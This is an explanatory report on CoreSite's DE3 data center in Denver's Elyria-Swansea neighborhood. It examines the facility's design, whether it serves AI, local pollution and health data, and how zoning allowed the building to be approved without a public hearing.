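# The CoreSite data center in Denver's Elyria-Swansea neighborhood and the opposition to it

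## What did CoreSite build in Elyria-Swansea, and is it an AI data center?

DE3 is a data center that the Denver company CoreSite began building in 2025 at 4900 Race Street, in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood of north Denver. It stands across the street from affordable apartments, in a largely Spanish-speaking area beside highways and an oil refinery. Residents object to its diesel generators, its use of water and electricity, and the lack of a public hearing before the city approved it. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in February that some also regard such buildings as a tool for surveilling immigrants. CoreSite replies that DE3 will carry a city's everyday data traffic, including emergency calls and online banking, and that it is not one of the giant AI facilities in the news. The GES Coalition, a residents' organization named for Globeville and Elyria-Swansea, leads the campaign against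 the project, which helped bring about the one-year moratorium on new data centers that Denver's city council passed on May 18, 2026. The moratorium does not affect DE3, which already had its permits.

### How a data center works

A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. The computers, called servers, store files, run websites and process payments. They sit in racks in large rooms called data halls. Most of the other equipment is there to power and cool the servers without interruption.

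Xcel Energy, the local utility, delivers electricity to the building at 13,200 volts, and equipment inside steps it down to 480, according to CoreSite's sales sheet, *Denver DE3*. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, runs the servers for the short time the diesel generators need to start. The project has 14 generators, according to Nevada Public Radio's *How the demand for power and data centers impact the American West*, and the site stores enough fuel for 24 hours. CoreSite promises its customers 100 percent uptime, so it specifies "N+1" for both the chillers and the generators, meaning one unit more than the full load needs.

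Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. At DE3, fans in the data halls move the warm air across coils of cold water. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, transfer the heat from that water to a second loop. This loop runs through cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. In cold weather, the towers can do much of the cooling with the chillers off. On its community page for the project, CoreSite estimates that about 75 percent of the cooling water evaporates. Cooling with air would save that water, but CoreSite says in *Community Questions*, its question-and-answer sheet for residents, that it would use more electricity.

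The industry sizes data centers by power more often than by floor space. Power is the rate at which a building uses electricity, measured here in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A building that draws 18 MW for an hour consumes 18 megawatt-hours. Developers tend to quote "critical" megawatts, which count only the power available to the servers and leave out chillers, pumps and lights. DE3 has 18 critical MW. Plautz (2026), in *The data center debate comes to Denver*, compared the building's consumption with that of nearly 20,000 households, which at 18 MW is a continuous draw of about 900 watts per household.

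In a multi-tenant data center, also called a colocation facility, the owner rents out space, power and cooling, and the customers bring their own computers. At DE3, a customer will be able to rent a single cabinet, a locked cage or a private suite. CoreSite compares its buildings to malls. A hyperscale data center houses one company, usually a cloud or AI firm, and CoreSite says it is typically five times as large as a multi-tenant one. The biggest projects are far larger than that. In June, The Colorado Sun (2026) described Oracle's 2,500 MW Project Jupiter in New Mexico and a proposal for up to 9,000 MW near the Great Salt Lake in Utah. Jupiter would need about 140 times the power of DE3.

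### The building, its owner and the planned campus

CoreSite says it was founded in 2001, and it runs 30 data centers in 11 US markets. American Tower, a publicly traded company best known for its cell towers, bought it in 2021. CoreSite has two older data centers in downtown Denver. DE1 occupies the historic Denver Gas and Electric Building, and DE2 opened in 2012. Fiber-optic lines will connect DE3 to both. CoreSite (2025) called DE3 the first purpose-built colocation data center in Denver in two decades when it marked a construction milestone that October.

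The three-story building stands at the corner of 49th Avenue and Race Street, next to the redevelopment of the National Western Stock Show grounds. Vina Apartments, an affordable housing project, is across the street, and the Tepeyac Community Health Center, a clinic for low-income patients, is a block away.

DE3 is the first of three buildings CoreSite has planned for the same 15 acres. The other two, DE4 and DE5, would bring the campus to between 590,000 and 600,000 square feet and 60 critical MW, probably with its own electrical substation. CoreSite says their construction depends on customer demand and does not expect it before 2030. The city's site plan allows for all three buildings, but planning department spokesperson Alex Foster said in Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026) that DE4 and DE5 had no permits yet. They will have to follow whatever rules Denver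 adopts after the moratorium.

Two press accounts got details of this plan wrong. Denver7's *Data Center could use more power than DIA* placed the campus's other two buildings "throughout Denver", apparently confusing DE4 and DE5 with the downtown sites. Bucket List Community News gave the whole campus's capacity as 18 MW, which is the capacity of DE3 alone. The figures of 65 to 75 MW in other reports cover all three buildings. CoreSite puts their full load at 66 MW, slightly above the 60 MW it advertises, perhaps because the advertised figure counts only the power used by the servers.

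Published figures for DE3's floor area also differ. News reports usually give 180,000 square feet, the figure in CoreSite's October 2025 press release, while the company's community page, sales sheet and product page all give about 170,000. CoreSite does not explain the gap of around six percent, which could come from rounding or from what the company counts as part of the building. Data Center Map's industry directory entry, *CoreSite Denver (DE3)*, lists only 97,000 square feet for DE3 and 322,000 for the campus. These figures most likely measure the rooms that hold servers, because the entry describes the campus figure as "data center space" and both are a little over half of the corresponding building totals. It is safest to describe DE3 as a building of 170,000 to 180,000 square feet, with perhaps 97,000 of them for customers' equipment.

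### From concrete plant to data center

A concrete plant occupied the land before CoreSite. The company says it spent nearly five months removing asbestos from the site and took out 2,454 cubic yards of landfill, enough to fill 175 dump trucks. It says cleaning the soil cost nearly $743,000.

CoreSite announced the campus in December 2023 and said it had conceptual approval for the three buildings (announcement as it appears in APMdigest's *CoreSite Announces Major Expansions in New York and Denver Data Center Campuses*). Denver approved the site plan in March 2025. CoreSite broke ground that year, and the frame had reached its full height by early October, according to *CoreSite Tops Out Denver data center* (Oladimeji, 2025). In mid-October the structure was still three floors of bare steel. It had walls by the time the city was debating a moratorium in 2026, according to Pagosa Daily Post's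 *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*.

The completion date has moved more than once. Data Center Map still shows a planned opening in 2025. CoreSite told residents it expected to complete the building in the summer of 2026, and The Colorado Sun reported in June that the company had completed the first phase that month. But in August, News From The States listed the project among the permitted construction that the moratorium had not stopped, and CoreSite's community page lists late 2026 as the date of operation. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because crews must test the power and cooling systems under load after the building is finished and before tenants can rely on them.

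DE3 was probably not running by December 2026, or not in any way that CoreSite had made public. At the start of that month, the company's community page still listed the opening as in the future, and CoreSite does not appear to have announced an opening since. Baxtel's *CoreSite*, an entry in another industry directory, marks DE3 as "fully operational", but the building is still described there as "targeted for availability in 2026". Someone may have changed the label when the expected year arrived.

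### Does DE3 serve AI?

In *Community Questions*, CoreSite begins its answer to "Is this an AI data center?" with "No". It adds that AI companies often train their models in hyperscale facilities, and that CoreSite does something else. On its community page, the company says it operates "multi-tenant data centers, not hyperscale AI data centers." Both answers combine the claim that the building is not hyperscale, which depends on its size and how many companies occupy it, with the claim that it is not an AI data center, which depends on what the servers do.

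The evidence supports the claim about size. DE3 will be an 18 MW facility with many tenants. Even the complete campus would fall below the 100 MW limit that Longmont, a city north of Denver, set in June to keep out hyperscale projects.

CoreSite's own marketing contradicts the claim about AI. In the 2023 announcement, Brian Warren, the executive in charge of development, tied the campus model to customer demand that had surged with "the increased adoption of artificial intelligence". In its October 2025 press release, CoreSite said it was building DE3 to meet demand for computing environments "that power artificial intelligence (AI), cloud and other mission-critical workloads." That fall, a company spokesperson told a reporter for the Mountain West News Bureau, a public radio collaboration, that CoreSite had picked the location for its industrial zoning and because it was close to future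 AI users in Denver. CoreSite's product page advertises DE3 as "Designed for High-Density Deployments", meaning racks that use a lot of power in little space. AI hardware is a leading reason to want such racks, though other heavy computing needs them too.

CoreSite as a whole also markets itself to AI customers. It calls itself "an AI accelerator" in an undated brochure, with examples including an autonomous-vehicle developer and a drug-development firm that works with brain imaging. CoreSite (2024) announced joining a program in which NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, certifies data centers to host its systems. A year later, a press release from CoreSite (2025) advertised that certification for a new multi-tenant building in Silicon Valley and called the building "AI-ready". So CoreSite does not treat "multi-tenant" and "AI" as opposites when talking to customers.

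Some evidence suggests that DE3 is not an AI data center. The certifications CoreSite plans for it cover data security, payment cards and health records, and do not include NVIDIA's program. CoreSite expects its customers to be technology and telecommunications companies, schools, government agencies, online retailers and healthcare providers. That list is believable for a city data center, and most of those customers do plenty of computing without AI. But "technology companies" is a broad category, and hospitals and retailers also run AI software.

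CoreSite has also made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. In March 2026 its spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told Axios that the company's facilities do not train AI models but support the kind of AI behind voice assistants and navigation apps. Training produces a model, and for the largest models it occupies enormous numbers of chips for weeks or months. Inference, which means using the finished model to answer requests, can run on far less hardware and often benefits from being near the user. An 18 MW building in the middle of a city suits inference well and would be a poor choice for training the largest models, but it could be used for smaller training jobs. CoreSite supplies the rooms and power while its tenants run the computers, and in its answers to residents it did not commit those tenants to avoiding training.

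DE3 is best described as a general-purpose data center with AI among its intended uses. How much of its use will be for AI depends on who rents the space, and CoreSite has described its expected customers only by category.

Whether DE3 is hyperscale has practical consequences for the people across the street. DE3 will use a small fraction of the power of the desert projects, and it will take that power from Xcel's grid, whereas Jupiter and the Utah project would each burn or convert natural gas on their own sites. The multi-tenant model also helps explain why the building is in a neighborhood, opposite an apartment building. CoreSite says its data centers must be close to businesses, people and networks, because distance slows down the applications its customers run. A facility for training models can go in the desert, but one that sells fast connections to Denver companies has to be in or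 near Denver.

Whether DE3 is used for AI makes much less difference. A diesel generator emits the same exhaust whether the servers store a bank's accounts or run a chatbot, and the cooling towers respond to heat regardless of its source. But AI could affect how much power and water the building uses. CoreSite says its data centers use on average about half the power and water they are designed for, because customers' demand doesn't all peak at once. Tenants who keep AI chips busy around the clock would bring DE3 closer to its design limits than tenants whose demand rises and falls with the working day.

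The objection about surveillance depends far more on who the tenants are than on the size of the building, and here the multi-tenant model may be worse for residents. Neighbors can usually name the single occupant of a hyperscale data center, but DE3 will have dozens of tenants, and CoreSite expects state and local government agencies to be among them.

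## Who lives around the site, and what pollution do they already bear?

Elyria Park and its playground lie next to the DE3 site. Across the street, the Tepeyac clinic and the Viña Apartments above it are part of a redevelopment that is turning a whole block into affordable housing and community space, according to CPR News' *Does the AI boom threaten local air quality?* (2025). The last part of that block, affordable housing for older people, was still half-built when *As states spend millions to woo data centers* (Oldham, 2026) described DE3's generators as just yards from it. Harmony Cummings, founder of a local group called the Greenhouse Connection Center, told Bucket List Community News that the data center is 75 feet from the senior building and no more than 150 feet from the park, a recreation center, the apartments and the clinic. Cummings opposes the data center, but her estimates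 fit the other descriptions of the street.

CoreSite says that Denver permitted DE3 a year before the senior housing, and that the company did not know about the housing at first. CPR News called the senior building "long-planned", and Pam Valenza, the clinic's chief health officer, at first thought CoreSite's excavators were there to start building it. Both accounts can be true, because a project can spend years in planning before it gets a permit. The clinic and Viña Apartments, though, were already open.

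### The residents

More than 10,000 people live in Globeville and Elyria-Swansea (GES), according to a health impact assessment that Denver published in 2014. The first two rows below show the assessment's figures for ethnicity and income, as reported by the Colorado Trust, a health foundation. The figures for insurance and home ownership come from *Denver's Central-70 Redevelopment and Local Hire* (Galemba, Gurara and colleagues, 2025), a University of Denver report on the widening of the local highway.

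| | Elyria-Swansea | Globeville | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic residents (2014 assessment) | 84% | 68% | 32% |
| Average household income (2014 assessment) | $44,700 | $39,200 | $73,100 |
| Adults without health insurance (2021) | 33.6% | 28.3% | 12.4% |
| Homes whose owners live in them (2022) | 40% and 48% (two census tracts) | 47% | 49% |

In more recent census data from the same report, the Hispanic share is about 50 percent in Globeville and 75 and 90 percent in Elyria-Swansea's two tracts. Globeville has therefore changed a good deal since the assessment, probably because rising prices have pushed out lower-income families. Elyria-Swansea is still overwhelmingly Latino, and about 31 percent of its residents were born abroad, many of them in Mexico. Renters' housing is often insecure. In a 2017 GES Coalition survey of 500 residents, 51 percent of the renters had no lease.

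### How homes and industry came to be mixed

Smelters, which extract metal from ore by heating it, began opening here in the 1870s. Their workers were mostly European immigrants who could not afford to live in Denver, so they built homes within walking distance of the furnaces. Swansea dates from 1870, after the Kansas Pacific and Union Pacific railroads arrived. Elyria followed in 1881, and Globeville took its name from the Globe smelter. Denver had annexed all three by 1903. As Mexican American families moved to Globeville, their households there grew from 12 in 1950 to 123 by 1965.

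The smelters processed gold, silver, copper, lead and zinc and left heavy metals in the soil and groundwater. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the affected four square miles a Superfund site, a badly contaminated area that the federal government takes responsibility for cleaning up. The cleanup is nearly complete. A nonprofit advocate told Galemba and colleagues that it had consisted of scraping off and replacing the topsoil, and some residents still distrust any project that involves digging. The contaminant CoreSite reported removing at DE3 was asbestos.

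Two interstate highways followed, with Interstate 25 finished in 1958 and the Globeville section of Interstate 70 in 1964. In Globeville, an elevated highway wall replaced 31 well-kept homes. In Elyria-Swansea, a viaduct cut through the neighborhood next to an elementary school that had opened in 1957. Residents objected then, and many objected again when the Colorado Department of Transportation (CDOT) decided to widen I-70. Opponents wanted the traffic rerouted north of the city, and they sued. CPR News' *Colorado built a park over I-70 to contain pollution* (2023) reports that the cases ended in a $550,000 settlement that paid for landscaping and a community health study. Low-income residents also got $100 in toll credit or bus passes. The work ran from 2018 to 2023 and replaced the viaduct with a trench, part of it under a four-acre park. About 200,000 vehicles a day now use that stretch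 of I-70.

The Suncor oil refinery is also nearby. Two major malfunctions there in 2017 forced people within two miles to shelter indoors. A dog food factory and several other plants add to the smell. In the decade before the 2014 assessment, more than a third of Denver's 983 odor complaints came from Globeville and Elyria-Swansea. Industrial and commercial businesses occupy more than two-thirds of the land in these neighborhoods, compared with one-third in Denver overall. Much of that land is still zoned for industry, which is why a data center was allowed there.

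### What the pollution figures measure

The most quoted recent figures come from an environmental justice summary that CoreSite filed with the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment (CDPHE) on February 24, 2026. According to Oldham's account of the summary, residents are exposed to more toxic air pollutants than people in 93 percent of the state's census tracts, and to more particulate pollution than people in 100 percent of them. About half of GES residents have low incomes, and most are people of color.

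The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's *Environmental Justice Summary Supplemental Information Form* requires a company to get its summary approved before it submits the main permit application. But the division issued DE3's generator permit in July 2025, seven months before this filing. The February summary therefore probably belongs to a later application, perhaps for a change to the permit, and cannot have influenced the original decision.

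Analysts calculate a percentile by estimating a pollutant's level in every census tract, an area of roughly 4,000 people, and finding the share of tracts with lower estimates. A score of 100 must have been rounded up, since no tract can rank above itself, but it still means the neighborhood's level is the highest in Colorado or very close to it.

A percentile shows how a tract ranks against others, not how polluted its air is. A tract at the 93rd percentile may be only a little dirtier than the median if most tracts have similar air, or much dirtier if a few have far worse air than the rest. The rank also doesn't show whether the air breaks a health standard.

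"Particulate pollution" in the summary may well mean diesel soot. Galemba and colleagues used EJScreen, the EPA's national mapping tool, and found that only 2 percent of US tracts had higher concentrations of diesel particles than Elyria-Swansea. For Globeville the figure was 0.5 percent. Yet both neighborhoods ranked low for the number of days above the federal standard for PM2.5, which covers all fine particles. Both results can be true because diesel soot makes up a small part of PM2.5 by weight, and much of the rest, such as wildfire smoke, spreads across whole regions. If this reading is right, GES has unusually high levels of a pollutant that DE3's generators will also emit, though its overall fine-particle pollution is much less unusual.

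The entire metropolitan area has a problem with ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and the American Lung Association ranks it eighth worst in the country. Denver's 2014 assessment also found that air pollution from the industrial plants in GES was not markedly higher than elsewhere in the city. That suggests traffic accounts for much of the difference between GES and other neighborhoods, and a University of Colorado study supports this. The study combined satellite measurements with vehicle counts to estimate pollution across the metro area in 2019 and found a hotspot around northern Denver, according to Denverite's *Denver's communities of color breathe dirtier air than white residents* (2024). CIRES, the university institute behind the study, attributed the higher exposure of Latino and Native American residents to living near highways and in formerly redlined areas, where lenders refused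 mortgages in the 1930s and 1940s.

Colorado's own mapping tool, EnviroScreen, combines environmental, health and demographic data into a single score. CDPHE's *Frequently asked questions*, written for the 2022 version, acknowledges several limits. Many of the environmental figures come from regulatory programs, so they do not necessarily represent what people breathe. Some data exist only for whole counties or tracts, and the tool applies the same value to every block inside them. It also cannot show that pollution caused anyone's illness. For DE3, the percentile cannot measure what the generators add, because a tract already at the top of the ranking stays there whether a new source is trivial or serious.

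### Health

Health records show that GES residents are sicker than other people in Denver, but how much of the illness comes from air pollution is less clear. CDOT's *Settlement Agreement* over the highway cites the 2014 assessment's finding that residents had more heart disease, diabetes, obesity and asthma than people in other Denver neighborhoods. Children also went to emergency rooms for asthma more often, especially near I-70 and its junction with I-25.

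The health study that came out of the settlement, dated 2024 but released in February 2025, found little improvement a decade later. The rate of asthma hospitalization in GES was significantly higher than Denver's average, and the study concluded that air pollution probably contributed to higher rates of childhood asthma. It also found a higher overall death rate and more diabetes, disability and congenital abnormalities. It found that deaths from heart disease may also be higher, but that this needed further research. It found no evidence of more depression, anxiety or suicide.

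Poverty, smoking, poor housing and lack of insurance can all worsen asthma or delay treatment until someone needs a hospital, and at least two of these are common in GES. It is also hard to separate the effects of different pollution sources. A CDPHE paper on the highway noted that the health problems of living beside a major road can resemble those of living near heavy industry, and GES residents live near both. Lunsford's (2025) Colorado State University dissertation, *An environmental justice framework analysis leveraging spatial mapping*, estimated the illness attributable to air pollution and found a higher burden in GES than in other Denver neighborhoods. Such estimates usually combine local pollution levels with risk rates from studies done elsewhere. They are good evidence that air pollution harms GES residents, but weaker evidence of how much harm it does.

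### The "most polluted ZIP code"

Organizers and reporters often describe 80216, the ZIP code that includes GES, as the most polluted in the country, or one of the most polluted. The claim goes back to ATTOM Data Solutions' *2016 Environmental Hazard Housing Risk Index* (2017). ATTOM is a property data company, and it wanted to know how environmental hazards relate to home prices. It compared 8,642 ZIP codes that had enough housing data, and gave each up to 250 points for each of four things:

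- the number of Superfund sites on the EPA's priority list
- the number of brownfields, meaning land whose reuse is complicated by possible contamination
- the number of facilities that report to the EPA's inventory of toxic releases
- the percentage of days without good air quality

ZIP code 80216 ranked first for environmental hazard risk with 455 points out of a possible 1,000, ahead of a ZIP code in San Bernardino, California, with 400. It ranked first again the next year, with 497 points, in ATTOM Data Solutions' *2017 Environmental Hazards Housing Risk Index* (2018).

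Three-quarters of the score therefore comes from counting sites. ATTOM did not account for how much each facility emitted, how far it was from homes, or whether its contamination could still reach people. A large ZIP code with a lot of old industrial land will rank as heavily polluted even if its air is ordinary, and air quality was the one category in which 80216 did not rank at the top. The area also includes part of River North, a redeveloping district to the south, according to Denver7's *Denver zip code named the most polluted in the country*. The ranking is also old, since the 2017 edition used data from 2015 and 2016, before the I-70 widening and before CoreSite bought its land.

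In 2017 and 2018, ZIP code 80216 had the worst combination of hazardous sites and air quality among the ZIP codes ATTOM compared. EJScreen's diesel figures are better evidence about the air, and they also show serious pollution.

### Colorado's legal test

Environmental justice is the principle that people should not bear an unfair share of pollution because of their race or income, and should have a real say in decisions about it. Cumulative impact is the combined effect of all the pollution in a place and the conditions, such as poverty or illness, that make it more harmful. Regulators have traditionally assessed one facility at a time, so a neighborhood can end up with a dozen polluters that each meet the rules.

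Colorado's Environmental Justice Act of 2021, as legislators amended it in 2023, defines a disproportionately impacted community mainly by census block group, a unit smaller than a tract. A block group qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 40 percent of residents live in low-income households, meaning below twice the federal poverty line
- more than 40 percent are people of color
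- more than half of households spend over 30 percent of their income on housing
- more than 20 percent of residents live in households with limited English
- its EnviroScreen score is above the 80th percentile

The law also covers certain categories of places, including mobile home parks and the state's two Ute reservations. Elyria-Swansea qualifies easily on ethnicity alone. A block group can qualify without any pollution data, so the neighborhood's legal status does not prove that its air is dirty.

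The status can bring grants, more chances to take part in permit decisions, and extra modeling or monitoring, but it did little to change DE3's engines. The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's *Construction Permit* (2025) places the site in a "Cumulatively Impacted Community", a related category in the state's air rules, so CoreSite had to use "reasonably available control technology". The division decided that the federal standard for new emergency engines, which CoreSite had to meet anyway, was enough. It had reached the same conclusion under a separate rule that applies because of the region's ozone problem.

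Colorado has begun to study cumulative impacts more directly, but not in Elyria-Swansea. The state chose the East Colfax area from 11 finalists for its first such analysis, according to Hoodline's *East Colfax Snags First Shot at Colorado's Big Environmental Equity Test* (2026). In 2022, the EPA's civil rights office began examining whether Colorado's air permitting complied with the ban on discrimination in federally funded programs, and it planned to hear from north Denver residents as part of the review (EPA, 2025).

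### Does a small new source matter more here?

Residents argue that a neighborhood with this history should not have to take on anything more. Julia Mote, who lives in Viña Apartments, told CPR News that pollution leaves a black film on the windows there and that nobody would have put the data center in a richer area. In Earthjustice's *Legislation Introduced to Ensure Common-Sense Guardrails on Data Centers in Colorado*, Renée Chacon, a co-founder of Womxn from the Mountain, objected to building data centers near vulnerable people before analyzing the effects.

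The medical argument against adding pollution here is sound, but it depends more on who lives nearby than on how polluted the area already is. Epidemiologists generally find that the risk from fine particles rises roughly in proportion to exposure at the levels common in American cities. If so, the same added dose raises the rate of illness by about the same percentage in a clean neighborhood as in a dirty one. But where asthma hospitalizations are already twice as common, a one percent increase means twice as many additional admissions per person. Old age and poor access to care increase the harm, and DE3 is next to senior housing and a clinic for low-income patients. The fairness argument does depend on existing pollution, and it would hold even if the medical effect were small.

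CoreSite tells residents that data centers produce "significantly fewer fumes and odors" than typical uses in industrial zones, and less traffic than an average office. Company spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told CPR News that nearby businesses, such as a repair shop that tests emissions from heavy diesel vehicles, run diesel engines far more regularly than DE3 will.

DE3 will probably produce less dust and truck exhaust than the concrete plant that used to occupy the site. A concrete plant raises dust by handling cement, sand and gravel throughout the working day, and it needs a steady stream of trucks. (CoreSite's answers to residents refer once to a "cement plant", which would be much dirtier because cement kilns burn fuel, but the company's community page and CPR News both describe a concrete plant.) The comparison is less certain for nitrogen oxides and diesel soot, because DE3 has 14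 engines of 5,040 horsepower each. Even if they rarely run, a concrete plant does not normally have such engines.

The answer also depends on whether DE3 is compared with the concrete plant that used to be there or with current conditions. State air records show that the plant stopped operating sometime after 2018, and CoreSite bought the land for $33.5 million in 2022. By the time DE3 opens, its neighbors will probably have gone four years or more without the plant, so any exhaust from the generators will add to the pollution they breathe now. The comparison with the plant is more relevant to whether a data center is a reasonable use of industrial land, since the site might otherwise have become another concrete plant or a truck depot.

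The plant's old emission reports to the state, together with a count of its trucks, would show how much pollution it brought to the neighborhood. CoreSite must record how long each generator runs and how much fuel the engines burn, so DE3's actual emissions will be fairly easy to calculate after a year or two. A model of how the exhaust spreads could then estimate pollutant concentrations, which matter more for health than total tonnage, at the clinic, the park and the senior housing.

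Air monitors at the property line could check the model, particularly if they started before the generators did. In an earlier study, which ran from January 2021 to August 2023, fifty residents of GES and two adjoining neighborhoods used consumer-grade monitors every six months, according to CU Boulder's *Our Research*. But the highway was under construction for much of that time, and dust and diesel equipment from the work may have made the air worse than usual. Hospital records are unlikely to help much, because the area has little more than 10,000 residents and an ordinary bad year for wildfire smoke or flu could easily hide the effect of a few generators.

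## How was it approved without a public hearing?

Denver held no hearing on DE3 because the land's zoning already allowed the building. Planners call this a use by right. The city council decides in advance which uses belong in each type of zone, and when an owner proposes one of them, city staff approve it if the design meets the code. Councilmember Darrell Watson, whose district includes Elyria-Swansea, gave residents this explanation at a crowded meeting in February 2026, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver’s Elyria-Swansea residents fight new data center*.

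### From zoning to building permits

The site is in an I-B zone, Denver's General Industrial District. The concrete plant had been there for 70 years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *CoreSite seeks tax agreement for Denver data center*, so CoreSite did not need to rezone the land when it bought it in December 2022. Neighbors had their chance to oppose industrial use of the site when the council adopted the zoning, probably in 2010, the year the current code dates from.

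The code had no category for data centers, so city staff then had to decide what kind of industrial use they were. The planning department said it had approved DE3 as "Wholesale Trade or Storage, General", according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Councilmember Paul Kashmann told Denver7 in August 2026 that the city had treated data centers more or less like any other industrial use. Data centers were not new to Denver, where the planning department counted 46, five of them occupying entire buildings, according to Axios.

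The storage category fits awkwardly, since an ordinary warehouse doesn't need 14 large diesel generators. Citizen Portal's *Data center debate ignites over community impact and incentives* (2024), a machine-written summary of an August 2024 council committee meeting, reports that CoreSite itself said data centers differ from traditional warehouses because they produce a lot of revenue and put little strain on local services.

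In principle, a resident could have challenged the storage category. According to the City and County of Denver's *Denver Zoning Code* page, people have 30 days to appeal a formal interpretation of the code to the Board of Adjustment, which hears zoning disputes, and 15 days to appeal a decision about a use the code does not list. But if staff applied the storage category while reviewing CoreSite's plans, they may not have published a separate decision that neighbors could notice. Even a successful appeal might not have stopped construction, because the city could have put the building in another industrial category.

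The next step was the site development plan. According to the City and County of Denver's *Site Development Plans* page, a developer first submits a concept. Once staff approve it, the developer submits a formal plan, which staff review, approve, and record. A project coordinator in the planning department runs the process and collects comments from other agencies. The city's outline of these steps includes no public hearing or notice to neighbors.

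Denver had approved CoreSite's concept by December 12, 2023, and it approved the formal site plan in March 2025. A site plan covers details such as building placement, drainage, sidewalks and landscaping. City staff can require changes to any of these that don't meet the code, but they can't reject a permitted use because neighbors object.

Developers can usually apply for building permits while staff are still reviewing the formal plan. Staff review those applications by checking the construction drawings against the building code, again without a hearing. The generators also needed an air permit, which the state issued.

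Residents could write to city staff or lobby the council at any point, but the city did not have to hold a hearing on their objections. A formal appeal would generally have had to show that staff had misapplied the code. Evidence about asthma or diesel exhaust would have helped little, because the code did not require the city to weigh environmental effects for this kind of project. Watson told residents at the February meeting that this was "the gap that we have" and promised to close it for future data centers.

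### Which approvals would have required a hearing?

CoreSite would have needed a rezoning to build on land zoned for houses. Zoning codes also allow some uses only after a board considers the specific site. Many cities call these conditional uses, and Denver's version is the special exception.

| Type of approval | Who decides | What neighbors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan for a use by right | City staff | Write to staff, or appeal an error in applying the code |
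| Special exception | Board of Adjustment | Testify at a public hearing |
| Rezoning | City council, after a planning board review | Testify at public hearings before both bodies |

The council can reject a rezoning, so developers who need one have a reason to win over neighbors early. When the council approved one Denver redevelopment that needed a rezoning, members stressed how long the developer and city had worked with the community beforehand, according to Citizen Portal.

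Some cities also let opponents appeal a use by right to elected officials. In Colorado Springs, staff can approve a data center on land already zoned for one, but opponents can appeal to the planning commission and then to the city council (Axios, *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs*, 2026). The commission spent more than 14 hours on appeals against a data center called Project Taurus and then denied them (Stafford, *Colorado Springs Planning Commission denies appeals in 'Project Taurus' data center*, 2026). A hearing in Denver might have ended the same way, since DE3 complied with the zoning.

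### Should the city have required a large development review?

At the February meeting, Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition asked why the planning department had not called for a large development review. This is a better procedural objection than the lack of a hearing, because Denver already had that review process and CoreSite's campus seems to be the kind of project it was for.

Denver introduced large development review in July 2019 for big sites that owners tend to develop in phases. Whenever staff receive a site plan application, they must consider whether the site needs a review, and the heads of the planning, public works and parks departments decide. The criteria on the city's *Large Development Review and Infrastructure Master Plans* page include whether the project covers more than five acres, whether it needs major changes to streets, storm drains or parks, and whether a plan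 adopted by the council recommends the review. CoreSite's campus covers about 15 acres and has three phases.

DE3 does not appear to have gone through large development review, which requires the developer to hold a community meeting. The city's list of completed reviews has no entry for Race Street, and Citizen Portal's *Data center project set to transform Denver economy* (2024), another machine-written summary, reports that CoreSite did not have to hold a community meeting.

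That doesn't prove the city broke its own rules, because the criteria are questions for the three department heads to consider, and the city does not describe size alone as decisive. The department heads may have reasoned that a single owner building on an existing street grid needed little coordination. But the city also lists projects of more than five acres among those that need an infrastructure master plan, a technical plan for streets, utilities and drainage across a large site. The department heads' reasons for not requiring a review of CoreSite's campus would show whether they made an exception or followed normal practice.

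The review would have guaranteed residents a meeting early in planning, but not a vote. At that meeting, the developer must present its concept and explain any later chances to comment. The review ends with a written agreement among city agencies about the studies and improvements a site needs.

### Are industrial zones mostly in communities of color?

Watson has also criticized where the code allows data centers. In August 2026, he told Denver7 that they can be built in industrial areas across the city, which he described as "predominantly communities of color".

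Watson's claim is true of Elyria-Swansea and plausible for the city as a whole. Much of Denver's industry lies along the railroads, the South Platte River and Interstate 70, near several neighborhoods where most residents are Latino or Black. But Watson did not cite a study, and one neighborhood isn't enough to show a citywide pattern.

A proper test would use the zoning map and census data to count the people who live within, say, a quarter mile of land where the code allows a data center. Counting acres could mislead, because some industrial tracts have almost no residents nearby. Some data centers are outside industrial areas, including CoreSite's two downtown, but those two occupy parts of older buildings. A new 15-acre campus is much easier to fit on industrial land.

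### Who knew about the project, and when?

Residents complained at the February meeting that the project had come so far without the community or the council seeing more of it. State Senator Julie Gonzales, who represents the area, told a legislative hearing on March 18, 2026, that "even local council members had no idea what was taking place," Oldham reported. CoreSite says it held two community meetings in partnership with Watson, in June and October 2024, and a job fair in July 2025. It also says it met the GES Coalition several times and answered many questions in writing.

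Gonzales was wrong if she meant the whole council, because members of a council committee knew about the data center by August 28, 2024, when they considered CoreSite's request for a $9 million tax break. They asked about the project's environmental and neighborhood effects for more than an hour, and the committee twice postponed its vote, according to Government Technology's *Denver Data Center Won't Pursue Tax Breaks Amid Concern*, a reprint of a 2024 newspaper report. Some members complained that they had too little information about the project's energy demand, and one called for better community engagement, according to Citizen Portal.

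Her remark better describes what happened next. CoreSite gave up the tax break that fall. Boulard (2024) reported the decision on November 5 in *New Data Center Project is Only the Latest in Company’s Growing Map*, while the site plan was still unfinished. Only the tax break needed the council's approval. Once CoreSite withdrew the request, city staff handled the rest of the process, and council members would have had to ask about its progress. At least some officials kept in touch with the project, because CoreSite says that "state and city leaders" came to celebrate the completion of the frame in October 2025.

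It is harder to tell how many residents knew. CoreSite's account of the 2024 meetings does not include how many people came or whether the company advertised them in Spanish. The first meeting took place at least six months after the city approved the concept. CoreSite says it waited because it had to follow the city's site design process before it could share features such as the building layout. That may explain the lack of detailed drawings, but CoreSite could still have met with residents earlier to discuss the number of buildings, their total floor area and their power capacity, which it had announced in a December 2023 press release.

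Organized opposition seems to have begun after the 2024 meetings. In May 2026, Denver7 reported that GES residents had been fighting the data center for about a year, which would mean they started around the time the city approved the site plan. *What triggered Denver's moratorium?*, a commentary posted to an online discussion group, credits Colorado Public Radio with first drawing attention to the project in mid-October 2025, when the steel frame was already up. The newspaper report on the tax break had appeared a year earlier, but the radio story may have been the first coverage that many people noticed.

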